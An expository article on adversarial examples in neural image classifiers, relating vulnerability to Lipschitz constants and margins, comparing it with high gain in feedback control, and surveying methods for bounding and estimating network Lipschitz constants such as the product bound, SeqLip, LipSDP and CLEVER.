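# Adversarial vulnerability as high input sensitivity: Lipschitz constants and gain in neural networks

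## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and margins

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) used a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every colour value by 0.007, up or down according to a rule they computed from the network itself. This shift matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and a human viewer cannot see it, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

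The obvious explanation for adversarial examples is that the network is too sensitive, so an invisible change to the input causes a very large change in the output. Engineers call the factor by which a system amplifies its input "gain", and they often accept high gain in amplifiers and controllers because it brings other benefits. Does excessive sensitivity cause the network's errors, and does the network need that sensitivity to be accurate on ordinary images? Answering either question requires an exact definition of sensitivity, and the most natural definition needs a correction.

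Before 2013, research on fooling classifiers covered only simple ones, and much of it concerned spam filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, gave a method for any classifier whose output varies smoothly with its input. They made a digit classifier read a "3" as a "7", and they got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time by adding as few as five to ten keywords. Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks. They made imperceptible changes to randomly chosen photographs that caused AlexNet to label every one an ostrich, and they coined the term "adversarial example" for such inputs.

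### How small is a small change?

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research runs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Each image is therefore a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds a second vector $\delta$ to it. No formula captures "looks the same to a person", so researchers ask instead for a small norm, a measure of the length of $\delta$, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does. Two norms matter most:

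$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which allows every colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

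The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Using the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in every coordinate gives a change with an ℓ2 length of $8/255\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the attacker could instead turn a single black pixel white, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Both budgets only approximate the real condition, that the true label stays the same, and what counts as small depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and people can easily read the altered digits. For the PDF files, Biggio and colleagues measured the size of a change by the number of keywords added.

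### Attacks, and what they can measure

A classifier computes one score per class, $F_1(x),\dots,F_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the right label, and backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight. The same procedure also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the direction to change each colour value to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss})$. An ℓ∞ constraint lets each coordinate change by up to ε independently of the others, so if the loss is roughly linear nearby, the most harmful perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, this single step with ε = 0.25 raised a small network's error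 rate to 89.4%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and return to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 algorithm already worked this way.

An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable on a given image, but not that it is robust. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other classifiers because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. The search escaped this flat region once the researchers added a term that drew it towards typical harmless files. Later work on defences also mistook failed attacks for evidence of robustness, on a larger scale. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) recounts that many of the defences accepted at a single conference that year were found, soon after the announcement,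 not to protect their networks adequately. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the standard test on images, so that defences are not tested only against attacks their inventors chose.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for large networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification is NP-complete even for standard feed-forward networks. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might break more images. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model stays correct within the budget, gives a lower bound. If a model classifies 60 of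 100 images correctly under AutoAttack and a proof covers 35 of them, its robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 35% and 60%.

Adversarial training uses attacks to make a model more robust. It replaces the usual objective, low average loss on the training data, with a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

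A gradient attack approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. Brau and colleagues point out that the attack may miss the worst change, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and doesn't guarantee robustness. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% with an early version that mixed clean and attacked images. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing (error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), so the improvement came from the choice of direction.

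### Sensitivity as a worst-case ratio

The Lipschitz constant makes "sensitive" exact. For the vector of scores $F$ it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

If $L$ is 10, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 can move the scores by at most 1. $L$ is a worst-case gain, and a typical change may have a far smaller effect. In one MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers misclassified every image after adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, produced an error rate of 4.3%.

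The global constant ranges over every possible input, including images that look like nothing at all. The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio restricted to a small neighbourhood of one input, and it ties directly to the gradient. Take a single score $f$ and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The total change in $f$ is the slope along the path, added up, and no slope can exceed the length of the gradient, so

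$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\;\le\;\max_{z}\|\nabla f(z)\|_2\;\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $z$ runs over the neighbourhood. A tiny step along the gradient at its steepest point comes as close to this limit as one likes. The local constant of a smooth score is therefore the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. (For the whole vector of scores, the largest singular value of the matrix of derivatives takes the place of the gradient norm.) The gradient at $x$ alone will not do. The stalled attacks on the PDF detector began at points where the gradient was close to zero, and the boundary was within reach all the same.

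When ℓ∞ measures the input change, the relevant size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This sum can be large even when every entry is small. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.05 with respect to each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving one coordinate by 8/255 changes the score by less than 0.002, but moving every coordinate by that amount in its harmful direction changes the score by about 4.8.

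### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Whether a change of 4.8 matters depends on how far ahead the winning score was. The margin $M$ is the difference between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Together, the margin and the Lipschitz constant guarantee that a small enough change to the input cannot change the predicted class. To prove this, let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ any rival, and suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ of ℓ2 length $r$ to the input. Let $a$ and $b$ be the resulting changes in $F_c$ and $F_j$.

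1. The scores as a whole move by at most $Lr$. These two are part of the whole, so $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le Lr$.
2. The lead of $c$ over $j$ changes by $a-b$. For a fixed value of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the lead shrinks most when $c$ falls exactly as much as $j$ rises, and then it shrinks by $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The loss is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$.
3. The lead was at least $M$ at the start, so at least $M-\sqrt2\,Lr$ remains. This is positive for every rival as long as

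$$r<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

No attack within that radius can change the prediction. With a margin of 2 and $L=10$, the radius is $2/(1.414\times10)\approx0.14$. At that distance, the winning score can fall by 1 and the rival score can rise by 1, which produces a tie. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which requires a margin of about 25 with the same $L$.

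Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the guarantee in this form. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) had proved a sharper one a year earlier in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They divide the lead over each rival class by the largest gradient norm of the difference $F_c-F_j$ within a ball of radius $R$ around the input. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of this quotient and $R$, because the gradient is bounded only inside the ball. They then choose the $R$ that makes this radius largest. They use a local bound because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, and a global constant would reflect only the transitions, where few real images lie. On networks with one hidden layer, their local guarantees were up to eight times larger than those from a global bound.

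A large radius proves safety, but a small one may only mean that the bound on $L$ is loose. For a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, whereas the adversarial changes they found had a median length of 0.97, about 80 times as large. They attributed a factor of about 40 to their upper bound on $L$, which exceeded the steepest slopes they could find by that factor, and a factor of only 1.13 to using the global constant instead of the local one. These factors are estimates, because a search can miss the steepest slopes. They suggest that part of Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of eight came from a loose global bound, although the two teams studied different networks.

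### Why only the ratio counts

Suppose the network with a margin of 2 and $L=10$ has all its scores multiplied by 10. The order of the scores stays the same on every input, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. Its Lipschitz constant rises to 100 and its margin to 20. It would therefore look ten times as sensitive if judged by its Lipschitz constant alone, or ten times as safe if judged by its margin alone. The radius is still $20/(\sqrt2\times100)\approx0.14$.

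Rescaling does change the network's reported confidence. With two classes, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the leading class a probability of 88% if it leads by 2 and practically 100% if it leads by 20. The 99.3% for "gibbon" is therefore a poor measure of how far the altered panda lies from the nearest picture with a different label. The standard training loss also keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so training tends to scale the scores up, which raises $L$. A trained network may have a large Lipschitz constant for this reason alone.

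A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out adversarial examples, because the guaranteed radius also depends on the margin. With $L=0.01$ and a margin of 0.0001, the radius is 0.007. Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded AlexNet's constant layer by layer, left out this condition when they wrote that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples.

Brau and colleagues tracked the margins of two networks as one CIFAR-10 image moved towards the decision boundary. An ordinary ResNet-56 started with a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. Its certified radius was about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34 by the formula above. This margin was a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but the network's prediction was guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance.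 If accuracy does require high sensitivity, that sensitivity must be steepness relative to the margin, because steepness alone changes with the units of the scores.

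## High gain in feedback control and the comparison with neural networks

In feedback control, accuracy can require high gain, and engineers can calculate exactly what that gain costs. A feedback controller measures the output of a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Take a heated room. Let $y$ be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside, and let $u$ be the heater's power, in units such that a power of 1 keeps the room one degree warmer. With time in hours, suppose the temperature follows

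$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-y+u.$$

At constant power, the gap between the room's temperature and its final value shrinks by about 63% every hour. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and they write this one as $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time.

The simplest controller sets the power to a constant $k$ times the measured error, so $u=k(r-y-v)$, where $r$ is the target and $v$ is the thermometer's error. If the thermometer is perfect, the room settles where $y=k(r-y)$, which leaves a steady error of $r/(1+k)$. With a target of 10 degrees and $k=9$, the room settles at 9 degrees, where the one-degree error times 9 gives the power needed to hold that temperature. The error cannot reach zero, because the heater would then switch off. With $k=99$, the room settles at 9.9 degrees, so the steady error falls from 10% to 1%.

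Now suppose the thermometer is noisy, and that $v$ is white noise (random error with equal power at every frequency) with a spectral density of 1. The noise enters the equation multiplied by $k$, so it adds $k^2$ to the variance of the temperature every hour. Meanwhile the loop pulls the temperature back at a rate of $1+k$, which removes $2(1+k)$ times the current variance every hour. The two balance at a variance of

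$$\frac{k^2}{2(1+k)}.$$

For $k=9$ the variance is 4.05, so the temperature typically varies by about 2 degrees. For $k=99$ the variance is 49, and the temperature varies by 7 degrees around a target of 10. The online course chapter *Feedback and P-control* therefore advises making $k$ only as large as acceptable performance requires.

The loop gain $H$ is the factor by which a signal is multiplied on one trip around the loop, through the controller and the plant. For constant signals in this room, $H=k$. Lecture notes for MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* define $S=1/(1+H)$, the fraction of the target that the output fails to follow, and $T=H/(1+H)$, the fraction of the sensor error that reaches the output. Good tracking needs a small $S$ and low sensitivity to noise needs a small $T$, but $S+T=1$ at every frequency, so both cannot be small at the same frequency. Targets mostly change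 slowly and sensor noise is mostly fast, so engineers usually aim for a high loop gain at low frequencies and a low one at high frequencies.

### An internal model in place of high gain

An integral controller takes this idea to its limit. It changes the power at a rate proportional to the error, rather than setting the power itself in proportion to the error. This gives $du/dt=c(r-y-v)$, which engineers write as $c/s$. The power stops changing only when the measured error is zero, so without noise the room settles exactly on target. With $c=0.25$, the output variance is $c/2=0.125$. A proportional controller with the same variance would need $k=0.64$ and would leave a steady error of 61%.

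The integral controller is slower, taking 11.7 hours to bring the room within 2% of its final temperature, compared with 0.4 hours with $k=9$. Raising $c$ doesn't help much, because any value above 0.25 makes this room's temperature overshoot and oscillate, as shown in the chapter *PI control*.

Wonham (2018) generalises from such cases in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. He writes that error feedback alone can reduce the final tracking error only with high loop gain. Adding an internal model of whatever generates the target reduces the error to exactly zero and requires only moderate average loop gain. In the heated room, the target is constant, and an integrator can model it because its output stays constant when its input is zero. The loop gain is moderate only on average, because the integrator has infinite gain for constant signals, as Boyd points out in *Integral action*.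 With $c=0.25$, however, the loop gain falls below 1 for signals that oscillate faster than about 0.24 radians per hour. With $k=9$, it stays above 1 up to about 9 radians per hour, so the loop responds to far more of the noise.

The model also makes the result less dependent on the plant. If the heater loses half its strength, the steady error with $k=9$ grows from 10% to 18%, while the error with the integral controller stays at zero. But the model must match how the target changes. If the target rises by one degree an hour, the integral controller ends up 4 degrees behind, and the proportional controller keeps falling further behind. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the general principle that a controller can hold the error at zero despite changes in the plant only if it uses feedback and contains a copy of the dynamics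 behind the signals it must handle.

Much of the fall in variance comes from the slow response rather than the internal model. A *proportional-integral (PI) controller*, $k(s+1)/s$, also has an internal model, but the designer can make it as fast as they like. With $k=10$, it matches the speed of the proportional controller with $k=9$. It has no steady error, and its variance is 5, slightly more than the proportional controller's 4.05. With an internal model, steady accuracy therefore doesn't require letting in more noise, but a fast response still does.

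### Loop gain and input-output gain

None of these controllers has a high worst-case gain from sensor noise to room temperature. For a linear system, the worst-case gain is the largest factor by which it multiplies any single frequency. For the proportional controllers that factor is $k/(1+k)$, which is always below 1. A higher $k$ raises the variance because the loop passes a wider range of frequencies, even though it amplifies none of them. But very fast noise reaches the heater's power multiplied by almost $k$, because the room responds too slowly to cancel it.

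| Controller | Steady error | Output variance | Hours to within 2% of final value | Worst-case gain, noise to temperature | Worst-case gain, noise to heater power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=9$ | 10% | 4.05 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 9 |
| $k=99$ | 1% | 49 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 99 |
| $0.25/s$ | 0 | 0.125 | 11.7 | 1 | 1 |
| $10(s+1)/s$ | 0 | 5 | 0.39 | 1 | 10 |

In this system, a neural network is arguably most like the controller, which turns a measurement into a command. A proportional controller on its own has a Lipschitz constant of $k$. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which uses semidefinite programming to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, likewise notes that when a network serves as a controller, this constant bounds the controller's gain.

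### The Lipschitz constant in control theory

The ordinary gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size. Its incremental gain is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. The two gains are equal for linear systems but can differ widely for others. For example, the function $f(x)=x\sin(100x)$ is never larger in magnitude than $x$, so its gain is 1, yet it has slopes of nearly 100 close to $x=1$. Incremental gain is the relevant kind for adversarial examples because they involve two nearby inputs with different outputs. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a control tutorial, treats "ℓ2 Lipschitz constant" and "incremental ℓ2 gain" as two names for the same quantity.

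The idea goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), which proved that a feedback loop keeps bounded signals bounded if its loop gain is less than one, and gave a matching result for continuity, which concerns the difference between two signals. If two inputs differ by $d$ and each trip around the loop multiplies a difference by at most 0.5, the total difference is at most $d(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=2d$. A loop gain below one is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The heated room is stable with a loop gain of 9 or 99 because its corrections oppose the error.

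Control theorists now apply these methods to neural networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant in a test of this kind for a feedback loop that contains the network. The size of the test depends on the width of the last layer but not on the depth of the network. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies incremental gain to the successive layers of a deep network.

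A non-robust feature is a function of the input that predicts the label on natural data but loses or reverses that correlation under a small perturbation. If some of these features are faint but informative patterns, a classifier has to amplify them to use them, and it then also amplifies an attacker's faint imitation of them. Relying on non-robust features would then act like high gain in a feedback controller, reducing ordinary error but increasing the response to small disturbances.

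No one seems to have published this further parallel, though some researchers have come close. Madry, a co-author of the paper that attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, called robust control theory "a powerful lens" for machine learning in keynote slides hosted by the US standards institute NIST, and gave adversarial training as his example. The nearest result is by Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. They studied a controller that uses a map learned from finite data to estimate a system's state from a high-dimensional sensor such as a camera. They proved that the most accurate estimators on the learned statistics tend to do poorly when the sensor's statistics change, and that larger and more varied training data give robustness but limit accuracy under normal conditions. However, they considered changes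 in the noise rather than attacks on a single image, and their abstract doesn't mention gain or non-robust features. The parallel is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested on networks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An ordinary image classifier has no feedback loop when it is in use. Training feeds errors back into the weights, but afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network computes its scores in one pass without measuring how wrong they are. *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (2023) adds a loop through a second network that feeds discrepancies in the output back to the input. Without a loop, a classifier has no counterpart to $S+T=1$, the identity that makes the thermostat's conflict unavoidable. Any conflict between accuracy and robustness in the classifier must therefore come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

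An attacker also chooses the changes to the input, while thermometer noise is random. The variances above come from H2 analysis, which measures amplification averaged over all frequencies, as Frank (2018) explains in *Control Theory Tutorial*. An attacker looks for the worst case, which in high dimensions is much larger than the average. In the previous section's example of a score with a slope of 0.05 in every coordinate, the worst change within the usual ℓ∞ budget moved the score by 4.8. Moving each coordinate just as far in a random direction typically changes the score by only 0.09, about 55 times less. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues argue that this gap may be a fundamental feature of classifiers on high-dimensional data, since even systems that withstand large random perturbations remain vulnerable to small adversarial ones.

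The difference weakens the most attractive part of the analogy. Against random noise, the slow integral controller performs much better than both proportional controllers. But an adversary who controls the thermometer can add a constant offset, and the integral controller passes all of it on to the room temperature, while the proportional controller with $k=9$ passes on 90%. The internal model does not protect against this, because a constant offset has the same effect on the controller as a change of target.

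Finally, an error of one degree in the room's temperature means the same for any controller, but a classifier's scores have no unit, so its Lipschitz constant means little by itself. The counterpart of gain is therefore the Lipschitz constant divided by the margin.

### Four consequences to test

If accurate networks are vulnerable for the reason that high-gain controllers are noisy, four things should be true of them.

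1. Accurate networks with standard training should have high sensitivity relative to their margins. Part of this is already certain. By the margin guarantee, the ResNet-56 that lost its whole margin within a distance of 0.07 must have had a local Lipschitz constant of at least 10 times that margin. For the network built to have a constant of at most 1, the ratio was below 3. What remains open is whether the sensitivity comes with the accuracy. If inaccurate or untrained networks are just as sensitive, accuracy is not the cause.

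2. The sensitivity should lie along weak but predictive directions. A thermostat with high gain amplifies a signal that contains real information, along with the noise. If attacks on networks mostly exploit directions that carry no information about the label on natural images, then the networks are sensitive for some other reason, and the analogy fails even if the first consequence holds. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the largely linear behaviour of networks, which explains how many small effects add up but does not settle whether those effects are useful.

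3. Reducing the sensitivity should cost clean accuracy, as lowering $k$ from 99 to 9 raises the steady error from 1% to 10%. The cost need not be large. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) compares controllers designed for ordinary noise with controllers designed for an adversary, and its bounds on the loss of performance depend on the plant. The loss is large if disturbances can push the system especially easily in one direction, and small if the system is about equally easy to push in all of them. A network that becomes less sensitive at no cost in accuracy had sensitivity that it did not need.

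4. A better representation of the classes should improve accuracy and robustness together, as an internal model of the target reduces both steady error and noise. Merely damping the network's response should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. This is the consequence with the weakest support from control theory, since the integral controller's advantage disappears when an adversary chooses the sensor error. A test therefore has to use worst-case attacks, and it has to compare networks under the same perturbation budget. It should also include images unlike the training data, because the integral controller tracks a constant target perfectly and still lags 4 degrees behind a rising one.

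## How a network's Lipschitz constant is bounded and estimated

To check whether accurate networks are unusually sensitive for their margins, researchers need a value for the Lipschitz constant. One run of the network gives the margin for an input, but the constant is a maximum over all pairs of possible inputs, which are too many to try. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is a value the constant provably cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a slope they have found. The two can be very far apart. For a ten-layer MNIST network, Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained an upper bound of 4.5 million and a lower bound of 108.

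### The product of the layers' norms

A feedforward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, with activation functions, which act on each neuron separately. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. A weight matrix $W$ stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which is its largest singular value. If one layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 3 and the next by a factor of 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. For $K$ layers this gives the product bound, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives in the same way:

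$$L\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2$$

The bound takes little computation. To find a spectral norm, a program repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescaling the result each time, and the vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux showed how to do this for convolutions, whose full matrices are too large to write down, using the software that computes gradients for training. They also extended the bound to networks with branches. A residual block, for example, adds its input to the output of a few layers, so its bound is 1 plus the bound for those layers. If the layers inside each block have a bound of 1, a chain of 27 blocks, as in ResNet-56, has a bound of $2^{27}$, or about 134 million.

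Szegedy and colleagues introduced the product bound in 2013 and applied it to AlexNet. Their bounds for its eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to about 790,000. With that value of $L$, even a margin of 10 guarantees robustness only within a radius of about 0.00001. Scaman and Virmaux got a product of 36 million for a copy of AlexNet with different weights.

### Why the product is too large

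Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x)=0.1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 1, so its spectral norm is 10. The second layer has weights 0.1 and 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2}\approx1.005$. The product of the two norms is about 10.05. But the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel, so $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. This function is steepest where both inputs are positive. The gradient there is $(1,1)$, so the true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

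The product is seven times too large because the layers' worst directions are not aligned. The first layer stretches most along $x_1$, but the second layer gives little weight to the neuron that receives $x_1$. The bound assumes that the difference leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The bound also depends on which weights are used to represent the same function. Replacing the weights 10 and 0.1 with 1 and 1 lowers the bound to exactly $\sqrt2$, while replacing them with 1,000 and 0.001 raises it to about 1,000.

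How far the product of the layers' norms exceeds a real network's Lipschitz constant depends on the weights, but Scaman and Virmaux worked out an idealised case. They assumed that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, and that these directions are random. The activation functions can partly align successive directions by switching neurons off, but in high dimensions this recovers only about $1/\pi$ of the stretching that perfect alignment would give. The product is then too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each activation layer, which compounds to about 100 for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them.

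To reduce this error, they proposed SeqLip, which bounds each pair of neighbouring layers together with the activation functions between them. They tested it on small networks with only two inputs so that a fine grid search could closely approximate the true constant. The last two columns of the table give the steepest slopes found by methods that need less computation.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Steepest slope at the data points | Simulated annealing |
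|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 6.77 | 5.80 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 5.40 | 5.27 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 5.77 |

From four to ten layers, the product bound grows almost 600-fold, while the steepest slope on the grid grows 2.6-fold. The bound is five times too large for the shallowest network and about 1,100 times too large for the deepest. Comparing product bounds across networks of different depths therefore mostly measures depth.

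### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is linear within any region of input space where the same neurons are active. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among these regions, so in principle one could compute it by checking every region. But 20 hidden neurons allow about a million combinations of active and inactive neurons, and 100 allow about $10^{30}$.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no method can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP. Their proof uses networks whose output is the sum of the hidden neurons, so the gradient in any region is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. They choose the weights so that every combination of active neurons occurs for some input. Finding the Lipschitz constant then means finding the subset of weight vectors with the longest sum. This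 is a case of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is NP-hard. The result applies to computing the exact value in the worst case, and does not rule out much better bounds than the product.

### LipSDP: a bound from semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* introduced LipSDP, which handles all the layers together. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta u$ be the resulting difference in what a particular neuron receives and $\Delta v$ the difference in what it passes on. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta v$ cannot have the opposite sign to $\Delta u$ and cannot be larger in size. A single inequality expresses both conditions:

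$$\Delta v\,(\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge 0$$

The sigmoid and tanh functions satisfy it too. LipSDP forgets everything else about the activation functions and keeps one such inequality for each neuron. It then looks for the smallest number $\rho$, along with a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each neuron, such that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta u_i-\Delta v_i)$$

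for all possible values of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta v_i$. In a real network the right-hand side cannot be negative, so $\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$ and therefore $L\le\sqrt\rho$. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that the quadratic expression it defines is never negative. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on $\rho$ and the weights. That makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard solvers find the global minimum.

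For the two-neuron network the whole argument fits on one line. Let $a=0.1\,\Delta v_1$ and $b=\Delta v_2$ be the two neurons' contributions to $\Delta f$. The neurons' inequalities become $a(\Delta x_1-a)\ge0$ and $b(\Delta x_2-b)\ge0$, and multiplying out confirms that

$$2\|\Delta x\|^2-(a+b)^2=4a(\Delta x_1-a)+4b(\Delta x_2-b)+2(\Delta x_1-a)^2+2(\Delta x_2-b)^2+(a-b)^2.$$

No term on the right can be negative, so $L\le\sqrt2$, which is the exact value. In effect, LipSDP searches for an identity of this kind. It gives each neuron its own weight, so the factors of 10 and 0.1 no longer affect the bound.

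The method's drawback is the size of its matrix, which has a row for every input coordinate and every neuron. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 neurons, which alone would give the matrix over four billion entries. Using one weight per layer instead of one per neuron makes the problem smaller but the bound looser. The original experiments used randomly generated networks, as well as classifiers for MNIST and for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

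Later research has mostly tried to make LipSDP faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restricts the weights so that most of the matrix is zero in a regular pattern. Other variants split the problem into smaller semidefinite programs or rewrite it for simpler iterative solvers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews these variants and still rates them as much less scalable than the product bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) trains networks to have a small bound, using the version of LipSDP with one weight per neuron.

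Upper bounds can also be local. Around a given image, many neurons are so far below zero that no small change to the image can activate them, so a local bound can leave them out. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) computed such bounds for an MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and AlexNet. The bounds grew with the size of the neighbourhood, and for large neighbourhoods the bound for a layer approached that layer's spectral norm. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) also describes LiPopt, a local method based on polynomial optimisation that at first required smooth activation functions and was later extended to ReLU.

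### Slopes found by sampling

Any measured slope is a lower bound on $L$. Measuring slopes takes only gradients, so it works on networks of any size. The best-known method of this kind is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018. It computes gradient norms at many random points near an image, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood from the largest norms. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives an estimated safe radius.

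A robustness certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* points out that sampled gradients do not guarantee one. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, and an attack may succeed inside it.

A steep region can be so small that random points will probably miss it. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1 everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.5001, where its slope is 1,001. Two extra ReLU neurons are enough to create the steep part. A thousand random points have about a 90% chance of all missing that part. Every sampled slope is then 1, so no statistical method can infer from the samples that a steeper part exists. The problem gets worse in high dimensions. A region that covers 99% of the range of each of the 3,072 coordinates of a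 CIFAR-10 image still makes up less than $10^{-13}$ of the total volume.

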